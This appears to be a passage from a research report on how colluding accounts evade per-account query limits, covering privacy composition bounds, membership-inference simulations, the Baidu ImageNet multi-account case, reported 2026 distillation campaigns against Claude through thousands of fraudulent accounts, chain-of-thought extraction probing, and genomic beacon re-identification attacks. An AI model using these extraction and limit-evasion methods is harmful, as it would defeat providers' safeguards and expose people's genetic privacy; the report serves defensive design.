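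Other systems do not have a square-root bound. *Cookie Monster* (2024) describes a privacy system for advertising measurement in which each browser keeps a separate budget for each querier, a company that requests statistics about the effect of its advertisements. Under its collusion theorem, the combined bound is the sum of the queriers' budgets, doubled unless their questions avoid each other's public data. Ten colluding queriers with a budget of 1 each would therefore have a combined bound of 10 or 20. This bound covers many kinds of answers and has no failure term, while Burnat's smaller figure requires Gaussian noise and allows a small chance that the limit fails.

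A later paper on the same subject, *Big Bird* (2025), notes that the Attribution specification for web browsers acknowledges the problem of collusion but still uses per-querier budgets as its main protection. *Big Bird* also found that when a system combines per-querier budgets with a limit that all queriers share, one querier can sometimes learn more than its own budget permits, even without collusion. Earlier analyses missed this because they modelled the two kinds of limit separately.

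The square root doesn't apply to the secret in the running example either, because noise slows a coalition only if its members have to average it away. If each of the 150,000 answers is exact and supplies a new piece of information, 15 accounts collect 15 times as much as one.

### How well the attack worked in simulation

Burnat tested the square-root rule by simulating membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record is in a dataset. In the simplest experiment, each account sent the same query 10,000 times and saw the target document's noisy score directly. The attack averaged all the scores and guessed whether the document was present. Burnat ran 10,000 trials for each combination of coalition size (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 accounts) and ε_acc (three values).

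AUC measures the attack's success as the chance of ranking a random case with the document above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. At ε_acc = 4, AUC rose from 0.531 for one account to 0.638 for twenty. The attack's margin over guessing grew about 4.5 times, matching the predicted factor of √20. All 15 combinations fell within two standard errors of the predicted value. At ε_acc = 1, even twenty accounts had only a small advantage.

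The other experiments came closer to a real service, where users see the returned documents and not the scores:

| What the attack used | ε_acc | AUC, 1 account | AUC, 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score, simplest experiment | 4 | 0.531 | 0.638 |
| Returned documents, collection of about 50 | 16 | 0.598 | 0.814 |
| Returned documents, a million passages | 16 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Internal noisy score, a million passages | 16 | 0.508 | 0.582 |

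With a small collection, an attack using only the returned documents was fairly successful, although its margin over guessing grew 3.2 times rather than 4.5. With a million passages, what users could see revealed almost nothing, even with twenty accounts and a very weak guarantee. The internal scores still revealed somewhat more, but ordinary users of that service would not see them. The form of the answer therefore mattered at least as much as the number of accounts. Internal access to a model returns numbers, so in this respect it is more like the score experiments than the document experiments.

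Coordination also mattered. In a version of the simplest experiment, AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.593 when only half of the twenty accounts asked about the target and the rest sent unrelated queries. Researchers who happen to pool answers to different questions may therefore learn much less about any one secret than a principal who directs every account at it.

The formal guarantee also suggests much more danger than the measured attack does. For fifty accounts at ε_acc = 1, the theorem allows the odds to shift more than a thousandfold. Yet Burnat calculates that, with a score gap closer to those found in real collections, this attack would return "present" less than 2.5 percentage points more often when the document is there than when it isn't. The results differ partly because the theorem covers every possible attack on the worst possible pair of collections, while the calculation covers one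 attack on a fairly typical pair. An operator that budgets by ε will therefore often be more cautious than the known attacks require.

All of this comes from a single-author preprint about document retrieval. Burnat ran the attacks on simulated services with the same kind of noise that the theorem assumes, so the close agreement between the theorem and the results confirms the mathematics and the code more than it predicts how a commercial service would behave. The lemma carries over best to internal access, because it assumes only that answers don't depend on which account asked. The ε figures carry over less well, because there is no agreed equivalent for a model's weights.

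### When the answer depends on the account

An operator can try to make the lemma fail by giving each account different answers to the same query. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, tested this on image encoders, which turn a picture into a long list of numbers. Users received those numbers, so the setting is unusually close to a service that returns activations.

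The defence added more noise to an account's answers the more varied its queries were, on the assumption that someone copying the whole encoder needs a wide range of pictures. A principal could avoid the extra noise by sending a narrower range of pictures from each account, so the defence also transformed the numbers it returned to each account in a different way, for example by scaling and mixing them. To combine two accounts' answers, the principal would first have to send some of the same pictures from both and work out how to convert one set of numbers into the other.

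Dubiński and colleagues measured how well a stolen copy of a model could sort pictures into ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. With 100,000 queries from one account, the copy reached 68% with no defence and 12% with the defence. Splitting the 100,000 queries between two accounts raised accuracy to 40%, which recovered about half of what the defence had taken away. The attacker achieved this even though the first 10,000 queries from each account were used to match the two accounts.

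More accounts helped less, and six accounts gave 27%. On pictures of house numbers, however, five accounts did better than two. The paper reports that ten accounts would leave no usable data. The researchers kept the total at 100,000 queries, so each of the ten accounts would have only 10,000 and would use them all on matching.

Under a per-account limit, each new account adds its own allowance instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Suppose that in the running example each extra account had to use 10,000 queries for matching. Matching would use up the extra accounts' whole allowance in the first month, and they would contribute fully from the second month on. Seven accounts could then collect the 150,000 different answers in three months, compared with five without matching. The real overhead would depend on the model and on how precisely the principal needed to match the answers, but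 a one-time overhead mainly delays a patient coalition rather than stopping it.

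## Recorded cases of limits evaded with many accounts

The clearest case from the research community involves a limit on how often teams could get test scores. The organisers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran a contest in which programs had to classify photographs with secret labels. Teams uploaded their programs' guesses to a test server, which returned an error rate. One error rate reveals almost nothing about the secret labels, but a team that gets many can keep adjusting its program until it suits those particular photographs. The organisers therefore allowed only two submissions a week.

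According to ImageNet (2015), a team from Baidu, a Chinese internet company, got around a limit of two submissions a week by using at least 30 accounts. The team made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. One account could have made about 48 in those 24 weeks, so five accounts would have been enough if the team had spread its submissions evenly. The extra accounts let it submit in bursts. It made more than 40 submissions in five days in March, which takes at least 21 accounts if the limit applies to any seven-day period.

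Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94% (The Register, 2015). The organisers explained that a team with many submissions could pick the best-scoring of several nearly identical programs, or use test results to choose what to develop next.

On a test set of 100,000 photographs, an error rate of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points from chance alone. The best score among 200 equally good programs with independent mistakes would therefore be about 0.18 points too good on average, almost as much as Baidu's lead over Google. The team's programs probably made many of the same mistakes, so the real gain from luck was smaller. But the estimate leaves out whatever the team gained by using test results to guide development.

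The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Ren Wu apologised "for this mistake" on the team's behalf and accepted the figure of about 200 submissions. Baidu dismissed him after an internal inquiry, and he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules. The rule on the test server's page, quoted in an earlier notice from ImageNet (2015), was that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." It did not specify whether "you" meant a person, a team or a company. A programme that limits researchers' queries would have to settle this in advance, because colleagues with separate accounts might honestly believe that each has a separate allowance.

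### Distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic reported the largest cases, in which it accuses Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says that developers there reached the model mostly through proxy services, which hold many accounts and resell access to them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If those accounts are part of the total, many of the 24,000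 also carried other customers' requests.

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported from the letter that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the number of accounts as more than 25,000.

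Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months. For DeepSeek, it counts over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total Anthropic reported for that company in February.

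In some of these campaigns, ordinary users wrote the questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded to Claude requests that customers had addressed to Moonshot's Kimi model, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A per-account limit doesn't stop such a buyer, because it can collect the answers without an account. The people who asked the questions may not know that anyone has pooled their questions.

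### Two sets of figures for Alibaba

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June, but the September total is about five times as large. The campaign may have grown after the letter, or Anthropic may have later found more of the earlier traffic. If the June count was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges came before 6 June, leaving at least 122 million for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier average of 640,000 a day but below the reported peak, so both counts could be right.

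The June figure of almost 25,000 accounts covers the whole campaign up to that point. The September figure of 3,500 is for the daily peak, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reports. Dividing 151 million exchanges by 3,500 accounts would therefore give a meaningless average of 43,000 per account, because the exchanges were counted over three months and the accounts at a peak.

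A campaign can use 25,000 accounts in total but only a few thousand at a time if the provider keeps banning them. However, the September report also describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned those, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool, whose size the report does not give. The total could reach 25,000 only if the second pool was much larger than the first or Alibaba kept refilling the pools. Without a total for May to July, the two account counts cannot be reconciled.

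### Exchanges per account

If a per-account limit had determined how many accounts each developer needed, the average account should have run close to it. Anthropic's figures give very different averages:

| Campaign and month of report | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek (February) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | about 670 | unknown |
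| Alibaba, whole campaign (June) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, peak (September) | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests (September) | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Zhipu (September) | 770,609 to over 3 million | 273 | 10 | 2,800 to 11,000 | 280 to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi (September) | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 270 | about 13 |

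The figure for Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, is a range because Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of its operation and over 3 million altogether, and it is unclear whether all of them went through the 273 accounts. The February average also combines very different rates. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts then, so each sent more than 3,400 requests on average, compared with around 560 for the other two developers' accounts.

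At the Alibaba peak, each account sent about 150 times as many requests per day as each account in Moonshot's relay. Accounts on different plans have different limits, and a long programming task uses far more of an allowance than a short question, even if both count as one exchange. Bans also distort the averages. The figure of 26 a day for Alibaba was calculated as if every account lasted all 45 days, but at the September peak rate an account would have sent its 1,150 requests in less than a day and a half.

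The figures are therefore weak evidence of where the limits were, but they show that some accounts could send at least 860 requests in a day. Some accounts also seem to have reached their limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises an advisory from three US security agencies, which reports that distillers used pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. The agencies say one sign of distillation is a new subscription that quickly reaches maximum usage.

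But usage limits were only one reason to have so many accounts. Chinese developers could not buy access openly, so they would have needed false or borrowed accounts even if Anthropic had set no limit on use. Having thousands of accounts also meant that losing a few to bans made little difference. The number of accounts in a campaign is therefore a poor measure of how much the usage limit constrained its operators.

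A tighter limit on each account would not have helped much. The average account in the June disclosure used only 1,150 exchanges in six weeks, so a limit of 10,000 a month would not have affected it. To cut that campaign to a tenth of its size without removing any accounts, Anthropic would have had to allow fewer than three exchanges per account per day, which would make the service useless to most honest customers.

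The cost of the accounts may not have been an obstacle either. The Cambridge index gives 50 cents as the typical price of passing a phone check, so 25,000 checks would cost $12,500. The real cost was probably higher because the accounts in these campaigns also needed a means of payment, although Anthropic says the proxy services often used stolen cards and credentials.

### The dispute over attribution

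All the counts of accounts in the table come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest here. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports US controls on exports to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, it is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheaper rivals trained on its answers could undercut it.

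Anthropic says it identified the February developers with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies had seen on their own services. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check these matches. Its evidence that the accounts worked together is easier to accept than its evidence about who directed them, because shared payment methods and synchronised traffic point to coordination whichever company was behind it. For a per-account limit, the coordination is what matters.

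Lawfare reports that Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. Neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have published account counts comparable to Anthropic's.

The US government supports the companies' account. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory that Help Net Security summarised, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say this has gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that the six companies spread their requests over several providers and cloud services to avoid detection at any one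 of them. If so, a provider that identified every account one principal held on its service would still see only part of what that principal had collected.

The advisory is useful as a second source, but it may draw partly on the companies' own data, and some of its details are hard to reconcile with other sources. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also says Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu.

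China's government rejects the accusations. Its Commerce Ministry says they have no basis in evidence or law, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and says that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. China had given a similar answer in July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology, as The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports.

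The accused companies have said much less. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or to AP in September.

Much of the public argument concerns whether the distillation was wrong. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as being about where theft ends and standard practice begins, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale. Anthropic agrees with the Chinese ministry that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to doing it covertly and without permission. Even if the ministry is right that the practice is normal, that would not settle whether a few principals controlled thousands of accounts. Anyone rebutting that claim would have to address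 the logs, which only Anthropic and perhaps its partners have seen.

### How far the cases apply to research access

The commercial account counts are a poor guide to research access. Nobody could pass off 25,000 accounts as genuine in a vetted programme with 40 research groups, and a banned group would have to reapply under a new identity, which takes much longer than switching to another pool. The ImageNet case is a better guide to scale, because its 30 accounts belonged to one team of working researchers at a well-known company, who had no need to hide where they were from. They were competing for a few tenths of a percentage point, so a programme should not assume that professional reputation alone will stop its members from opening extra accounts.

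Research status can attract false accounts. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had tightened its checks on these routes. They lead to ordinary text access, sometimes on easier terms. Access to a model's internals would be more useful to a distiller, but a small programme could also examine each applicant more closely.

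A genuine affiliation doesn't guarantee that a researcher will respect the rules either. Anthropic's September report describes a scientist working in "a credible institutional context" who used Claude for weeks from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Someone used another account to draft a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory, and that account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These users were evading a regional ban, so their cases don't establish how often researchers who can apply openly would evade a query limit.

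The campaigns also show that finding a weakness can take far fewer queries than exploiting it. Anthropic withholds Claude's full chain of thought from users, and several developers tried to obtain it because it is valuable for training. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different approach. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful approaches in a larger campaign. A single account allowed 10,000 queries a month could have finished such a test early in its second month.

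The number of exchanges these campaigns collected is a poor guide to how many an attacker needs for distillation. Anthropic says its own research achieved significant improvements with fewer, but it does not say how many fewer. Access to a model's internals could reduce the number further, since each answer could contain thousands of activations or output scores instead of a passage of text. It might also make little difference to a developer who only wants good answers to imitate. None of the reported campaigns involved activations or gradients, so they do not show how much internal access would help.

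When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is evidence against relying on new model versions to slow a patient coalition. A distiller can use answers from the old and new versions together, unlike someone combining output scores.

Anthropic has not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Restricting access may have prevented such attempts, but developers attempting distillation also had easier targets in the public models. They would have more reason to attack a restricted programme if it offered something they could not get elsewhere, as internal access would.

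Late detection would also harm a laboratory more than it harmed ImageNet. ImageNet's organisers noticed the extra accounts after five and a half months, and could still undo much of the advantage by declaring the results not comparable. A laboratory that discovered a coalition after the same delay could close the coalition's accounts, but the coalition would keep every answer it had collected.

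## Pooling between real researchers, between institutions and over time

Identity checks don't help when real researchers share the answers they get, because their accounts are genuine. The distillation campaigns, by contrast, used false or borrowed accounts, which a provider can at least try to find and ban.

Much of this pooling is ordinary research. Co-authors combine their measurements, and many journals expect them to publish the data behind a paper. A researcher who moves to another university takes her files and may receive a fresh allowance through her new employer. If ten groups each publish 10,000 answers, anyone can download 100,000 answers without an account. In the example of a secret that takes 150,000 answers, a principal with one account would then need five months instead of 15, if the published answers were all different and useful to him.

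When a second group replicates a study by repeating the first group's queries, it learns nothing new if the service returns exact answers. But if the service adds fresh noise each time, the two groups can pool their answers to average out part of the noise.

Zhang and He (2023) show in *DProvDB* that if all the analysts of a database collude, their combined leakage is at least the largest leakage to any one of them and at most the sum of the leakages to each. For two groups with an ε of 1 each, the total is between 1 and 2. Giving both groups the same stored answers keeps it at 1, while adding fresh noise for each group can push it towards 2. Zhang and He designed their system for analysts who are forbidden by law or regulation to share answers. A research programme can't easily adopt that rule, because its members are supposed to publish.

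### Planning questions together

Colleagues can merge their answers after they finish, or use each other's answers to decide what to ask next. Suppose two colleagues want to find a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and each may ask five questions of the form "Is it greater than x?" If they take turns and share every answer, they can halve the range ten times and find the number. If they work separately and each halves the range five times, they ask the same five questions, so merging their answers still leaves 32 candidates.

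With differentially private answers, planning together can still help in practice, but it doesn't raise the worst-case bound. This needs its own proof because the composition theorems described earlier add up single answers, whereas here each researcher's whole session has a single guarantee, and the sessions run at the same time. Ann's guarantee covers questions she chooses after seeing her own earlier answers. But if she chooses her next question after hearing one of Bob's answers, that question already depends on the protected data through his answer.

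Vadhan and Zhang's concurrent composition theorem of 2023, which *Cookie Monster* uses in its analysis of collusion, covers this situation. If the sessions have guarantees of ε₁ to εₙ and use independent randomness, then together they satisfy

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n,$$

however the researchers interleave their questions. An operator that budgets for the sum doesn't have to find out whether colleagues planned an attack together or merged their files a year later.

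### Genomic beacons

Research on genomic beacons provides the most detailed evidence on collusion against per-user limits. A beacon is a web service that answers yes or no to questions such as whether any genome in a dataset has an A at a certain position on chromosome 1. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health started the Beacon Project to test whether institutions would share genetic data in this simple form. It considered the risk to individuals acceptable because the answers were limited, each beacon combined many genomes, and an attacker would already need the target's genome.

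Such an attacker could still learn whether the target was in the dataset. The Register gave the example of a database of people with heart disease, lung cancer or autism, where being included reveals a diagnosis.

Shringarpure and Bustamante (2015), in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, showed how to find out whether a person's genome is in a beacon. The attacker asks about variants the target is known to have and counts the yes answers. If the target is in the beacon, nearly every answer is yes. Otherwise, a yes requires someone else in the beacon to have the same variant, so more of the answers are no. In simulations, the attack took 5,000 queries to identify a person in a beacon of 1,000 people. It took only 250 in a beacon of 65 Europeans, and 1,000 to detect a volunteer's genome in a beacon already in use.

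Some questions reveal far more than others. Each person has two copies of most chromosomes, so a beacon of N people contains 2N copies. If a fraction f of the copies in the population carry a variant, the chance that the beacon contains it without the target is

$$1-(1-f)^{2N}.$$

With 1,000 people and a variant on 1 in 10,000 copies, this chance is about 18%. A yes then multiplies the odds that the target is in the beacon by about 5.5. Three such answers multiply the odds by almost 170 if the variants occur independently. A variant on 1 in 100 copies is almost certain to be in the beacon anyway, so a yes barely changes the odds.

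In 2017, Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks* by asking about the rarest variants first. In a beacon of 251 Europeans, an attacker who knew how common each variant was among Europeans needed three variants to identify every member tested, with a false alarm rate of 5%. An attacker with only East Asian frequencies needed 36. A cap of a few thousand queries would have stopped neither, so Raisaro and colleagues proposed a limit based on what each answer reveals.

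### A budget for each person in the database

Under their scheme, every user has a separate budget for every person in the beacon. The budget starts at b, and each yes answer that a person's genome contributes to reduces it by r:

$$b=-\ln p, \qquad r=-\ln\!\left(1-(1-f)^{2N}\right).$$

Here the operator doesn't let the chance of one user getting all the yes answers by luck fall below p. When a person's remaining budget is too small, the service ignores that person's genome when answering that user. It then answers no unless someone else with the variant still has enough budget.

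At p = 0.05, the budget b is about 3.0. In the beacon of 1,000 people, a yes to a question about a variant found on 1 in 10,000 copies uses 1.7 of it, and the remaining 1.3 is too little for a second question of the same kind. Questions about common variants use almost none of the budget. When Raisaro and colleagues simulated an honest user, based on 12 weeks of logs from a similar service, the first 2,000 queries had no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

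Two colleagues can easily get around this limit by combining their answers. If Ann asks about one of the target's rare variants and Bob asks about another, both can get a yes. Each yes has an 18% chance of occurring by luck, so the chance of both is 18% of 18%, or about 3%. Neither Ann nor Bob could get below 5% alone.

Raisaro and colleagues' scheme assumes that the operator has verified each user's identity, that each user has one account, and that users don't collude. They wrote that a scheme that worked against colluding users would have a "dramatic impact" on the usefulness of the beacon. They thought the assumption reasonable because a colluder has to involve another person. They considered it a greater risk that one person would use several accounts, since that person can work faster and doesn't need to exchange files. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks on a patient's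 privacy, but it is much weaker for a programme whose members already work together and share files for other reasons.

Under the formula, to keep five colluding users above a combined p of 0.05, the operator would have to keep each of them above the fifth root of 0.05, which is about 0.55. In a beacon of 1,000 people, nobody could then get a truthful yes about a variant on fewer than about 1 in 2,500 copies, compared with about 1 in 39,000 without the allowance for collusion. In the logs that Raisaro and colleagues used, 85% of queries concerned variants on fewer than 1 in 1,000 copies, so the stricter limit would probably block many of the questions that geneticists most want to ask.

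They also tested two defences that don't depend on accounts. The first hides every variant that only one person in the beacon has, which removed 40% of the variants in their test. The second hides a random 15% of those single-person variants and held the attack's success to about 35%. Under either defence, a coalition has no advantage over a single user, because the service gives everyone the same altered answers.

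### The Portuguese Beacon

In *The Portuguese Beacon*, Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues (2026) put the budget scheme into a working service, which they describe as the first beacon with a safeguard against re-identification. It applies to users without permission to see a dataset who want to know whether it is worth requesting access. In 100 simulated attacks at p = 0.1, a lone attacker asked an average of 20 questions (range 1 to 52) before the service hid the target.

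Oliveira and colleagues found that even at p = 0.5, five colluding users could identify someone if they knew the value of p. They would avoid variants too rare for the budget, track how much of it they had used, and hand over to the next user when it ran out. This fits the formula, because with five users 0.5⁵ is about 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, while with four users 0.5⁴ is about 0.06.

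The operators therefore keep p secret. A group that doesn't know p can't tell whether a "no" means the target is absent or the budget has run out. Oliveira and colleagues report that if p is high enough, these "no" answers set the attack back by as much as each member's "yes" answers had advanced it.

But the secret may be hard to keep. Someone who knows that his own genome is in the dataset could ask about his own variants until he got a false no. The formula and the frequencies of many variants are public. If he also knew the size of the dataset, he could work out how much of the budget he had used before and after that question, which would give a range for p. He could then tell the others. This is an inference from the published design, and Oliveira and colleagues don't report testing it.

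*Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons*, a 2019 description of the project, recommends usage quotas together with terms of use that forbid re-identification. Quotas would be harder for a laboratory to design than for a beacon operator, because nobody has published a comparable way to decide how much a set of activations should count against a quota.

### Partners who know different things

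Institutions that collude can pool outside knowledge as well as answers. The collusion theorem in *Cookie Monster*, the system for advertising measurement, accounts for this knowledge. Suppose a shoe shop wants to know how many buyers saw its advertisement on a news site. The shop already knows about purchases on its own site, and the news site knows which advertisements it displayed. *Cookie Monster* calls such events public to the company that observes them, even though nobody else can see them.

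The combined bound is the sum of the companies' budgets, doubled if any of their queries uses events that are public to a member of the coalition. If the shop has a budget of 2 and the news site a budget of 1, the bound is 3, or 6 if doubled. The odds about what happened on a device can shift by a factor of about 20 under a bound of 3 and about 400 under a bound of 6.

The factor of two arises because the proof compares records in two steps. The guarantee concerns the difference between a device's full record and a reduced version containing only what the coalition already knows. The proof first replaces the full record with an empty one, which adds a privacy loss of at most ε for each company. It then replaces the empty record with the reduced one, which can add the same amount again. If the queries ignore everything the coalition already knows, the empty and reduced records give identical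 answers, so the second step adds no privacy loss.

The shop's question meets this condition when the shop acts alone, because the question uses only advertisements on other sites. Once the news site joins the coalition, the same question uses events that a member already knows about, and the larger bound applies. To tell which bound is right, the operator has to know who is working with whom as well as what the question is.

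The theorem appears in an appendix that has not been peer-reviewed, and its proof assumes that the colluders cannot influence the data as they go along. How much colluders can learn probably also depends on outside knowledge when they have access to a model's internals. For example, a group with a modest number of activations could learn more from them if a partner already knew the model's architecture.

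### Running totals and resets

One researcher can also pool answers over time by saving the results of earlier queries. To limit what she accumulates, the operator needs to carry a running total of leakage from one month to the next, and privacy researchers have two tools for this. A privacy filter blocks any answer that would push the total past a fixed cap, while a privacy odometer only reports the total at any moment.

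The filter in *Cookie Monster* uses the simplest rule. After k answers, it blocks the next one if

$$\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_{k+1}>\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}.$$

The researcher may choose the accuracy of each answer, and therefore its ε, as she goes. The square-root formula for advanced composition is harder to use this way, because the form given earlier requires the operator to fix the number of answers and their ε in advance.

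A filter limits total leakage only if its budget is never reset. With a cap of 1 that resets every day, the bound after 30 days of questions about the same data is 30. *Cookie Monster* avoids this by dividing time into epochs, such as weeks, and giving each week's data its own filter, whose budget never resets. The guarantee still covers only one week at a time, so if a company uses its full budget of 1 on every week's data, the bound on what it can learn about a device over a year is 52.

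Longer epochs give stronger protection but exhaust the budget sooner. In one test, the researchers compared their system with a design that kept a single central budget for all devices. The central design answered 3 of 80 queries before its budget ran out with seven-day epochs, and only one with epochs of about a month. Those queries needed accurate answers about advertising, so the figures don't predict how long a budget for activations would last. They do show why operators are tempted to allow resets.

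### What an update resets

New data can also make old answers more revealing. If a beacon answers no about a variant in March and yes in April, someone who joined in between must have it. *Genome Reconstruction Attacks Against Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (2020) describes an attack that uses this weakness to rebuild a substantial part of a person's genome, if the attacker knows that the person joined in a recent update. Unlike the membership attacks, it doesn't require the attacker to have the target's genome already. The later *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* describes a way to reconstruct genomes with the help of summary statistics, so a separate data release can also add to what a beacon reveals.

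The Portuguese service stores each user's past answers and repeats them when the same user asks again. If it kept doing this after an update, a single user couldn't get both the old and new answers by waiting and asking again. Two users could still compare them if one asked before the update and the other after it.

Oliveira and colleagues plan to recalculate all budgets from the stored queries whenever the dataset grows, but this has not yet happened. In a beacon of 1,000 people, a yes answer about a variant with an allele frequency of 1 in 10,000 uses 1.7 of a user's budget. With 10,000 people, it uses 0.15. If the operator applied the new amount to old queries, a user who had received that answer from the smaller beacon would get back more than half of a budget of 3.0. But her old answer would still be equally strong evidence about anyone who was in the smaller beacon. A safer rule would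 deduct the amount that applied when the service gave each answer.

A laboratory also has to decide whether to restart each researcher's query count when it releases a new model. If it allows 10,000 queries per version and releases a version every two months, a researcher can collect 60,000 answers a year, and the query budget becomes a slow rate limit. Whether this matters depends on which secret the limit protects. Restarting the count can be reasonable for the output layer, because old answers may not fit the new version. It is not reasonable for the model's width or for distillation, because old answers often remain useful. Text that the old model memorised may also be in the new one's training data, so a fresh budget would let researchers continue trying to extract it.

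Comparing model versions from before and after an update could also reveal something that neither version reveals alone. If a laboratory repairs a weakness in its safeguards, researchers who pool activations from before and after the repair could look for the signals that changed, even if each of them studied only one version.

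## Verifying identity and limiting each person to one account

Identity checks can help against a principal who holds several accounts if they establish whether the principal behind each new account already has one. They don't stop genuine colleagues from sharing answers.

Verification can establish whether an applicant is a real person, whether she is who she claims to be, and whether she already has an account. Suppose Leila sends a laboratory a photo of her passport and a live selfie in May, and the laboratory approves her. In July she applies again with the same passport and a different e-mail address. She can pass the first two checks again because she is a real person using her own passport. The laboratory will notice that she already has an account only if it compares her July application with earlier ones.

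An organization can also detect a repeat visit without knowing anyone's name. In some elections, officials mark each voter's finger with ink, which shows that a person has voted but not who she is. A per-person limit on queries needs this kind of check, and so does the certifying authority in Douceur's remedy for false accounts.

### What the common checks establish

| Check | Is this a real person? | Is it the person claimed? | Does this person already have an account? |
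|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | No | No, but it can limit accounts per number |
| Identity document and live image | Good evidence | Good evidence | Only if the service compares applicants |
| Institutional login | Good evidence | As good as the institution's own checks | Only within one institution |
| ORCID iD | No | No | No |

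A payment check shows that the applicant can use a particular card or bank account. It costs nothing extra for an honest customer who was already going to pay, but one person can hold several cards. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds that subscription fees burden people with low incomes most and are too small to deter very profitable abuse.

A phone check shows that the applicant can receive a code at a given number. It takes an honest applicant about a minute, but false verifications are cheap to buy. Adler and colleagues argue more generally that phone numbers, e-mail addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

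In a document check, the applicant photographs her passport or driving licence and then her own face. The service checks that the document is genuine and that the faces match. This is much better evidence of who she is, but she must hand over sensitive personal data. The check fails if someone forges the document or the image. It also fails, in a sense, if someone passes it honestly and then lets another person use the account.

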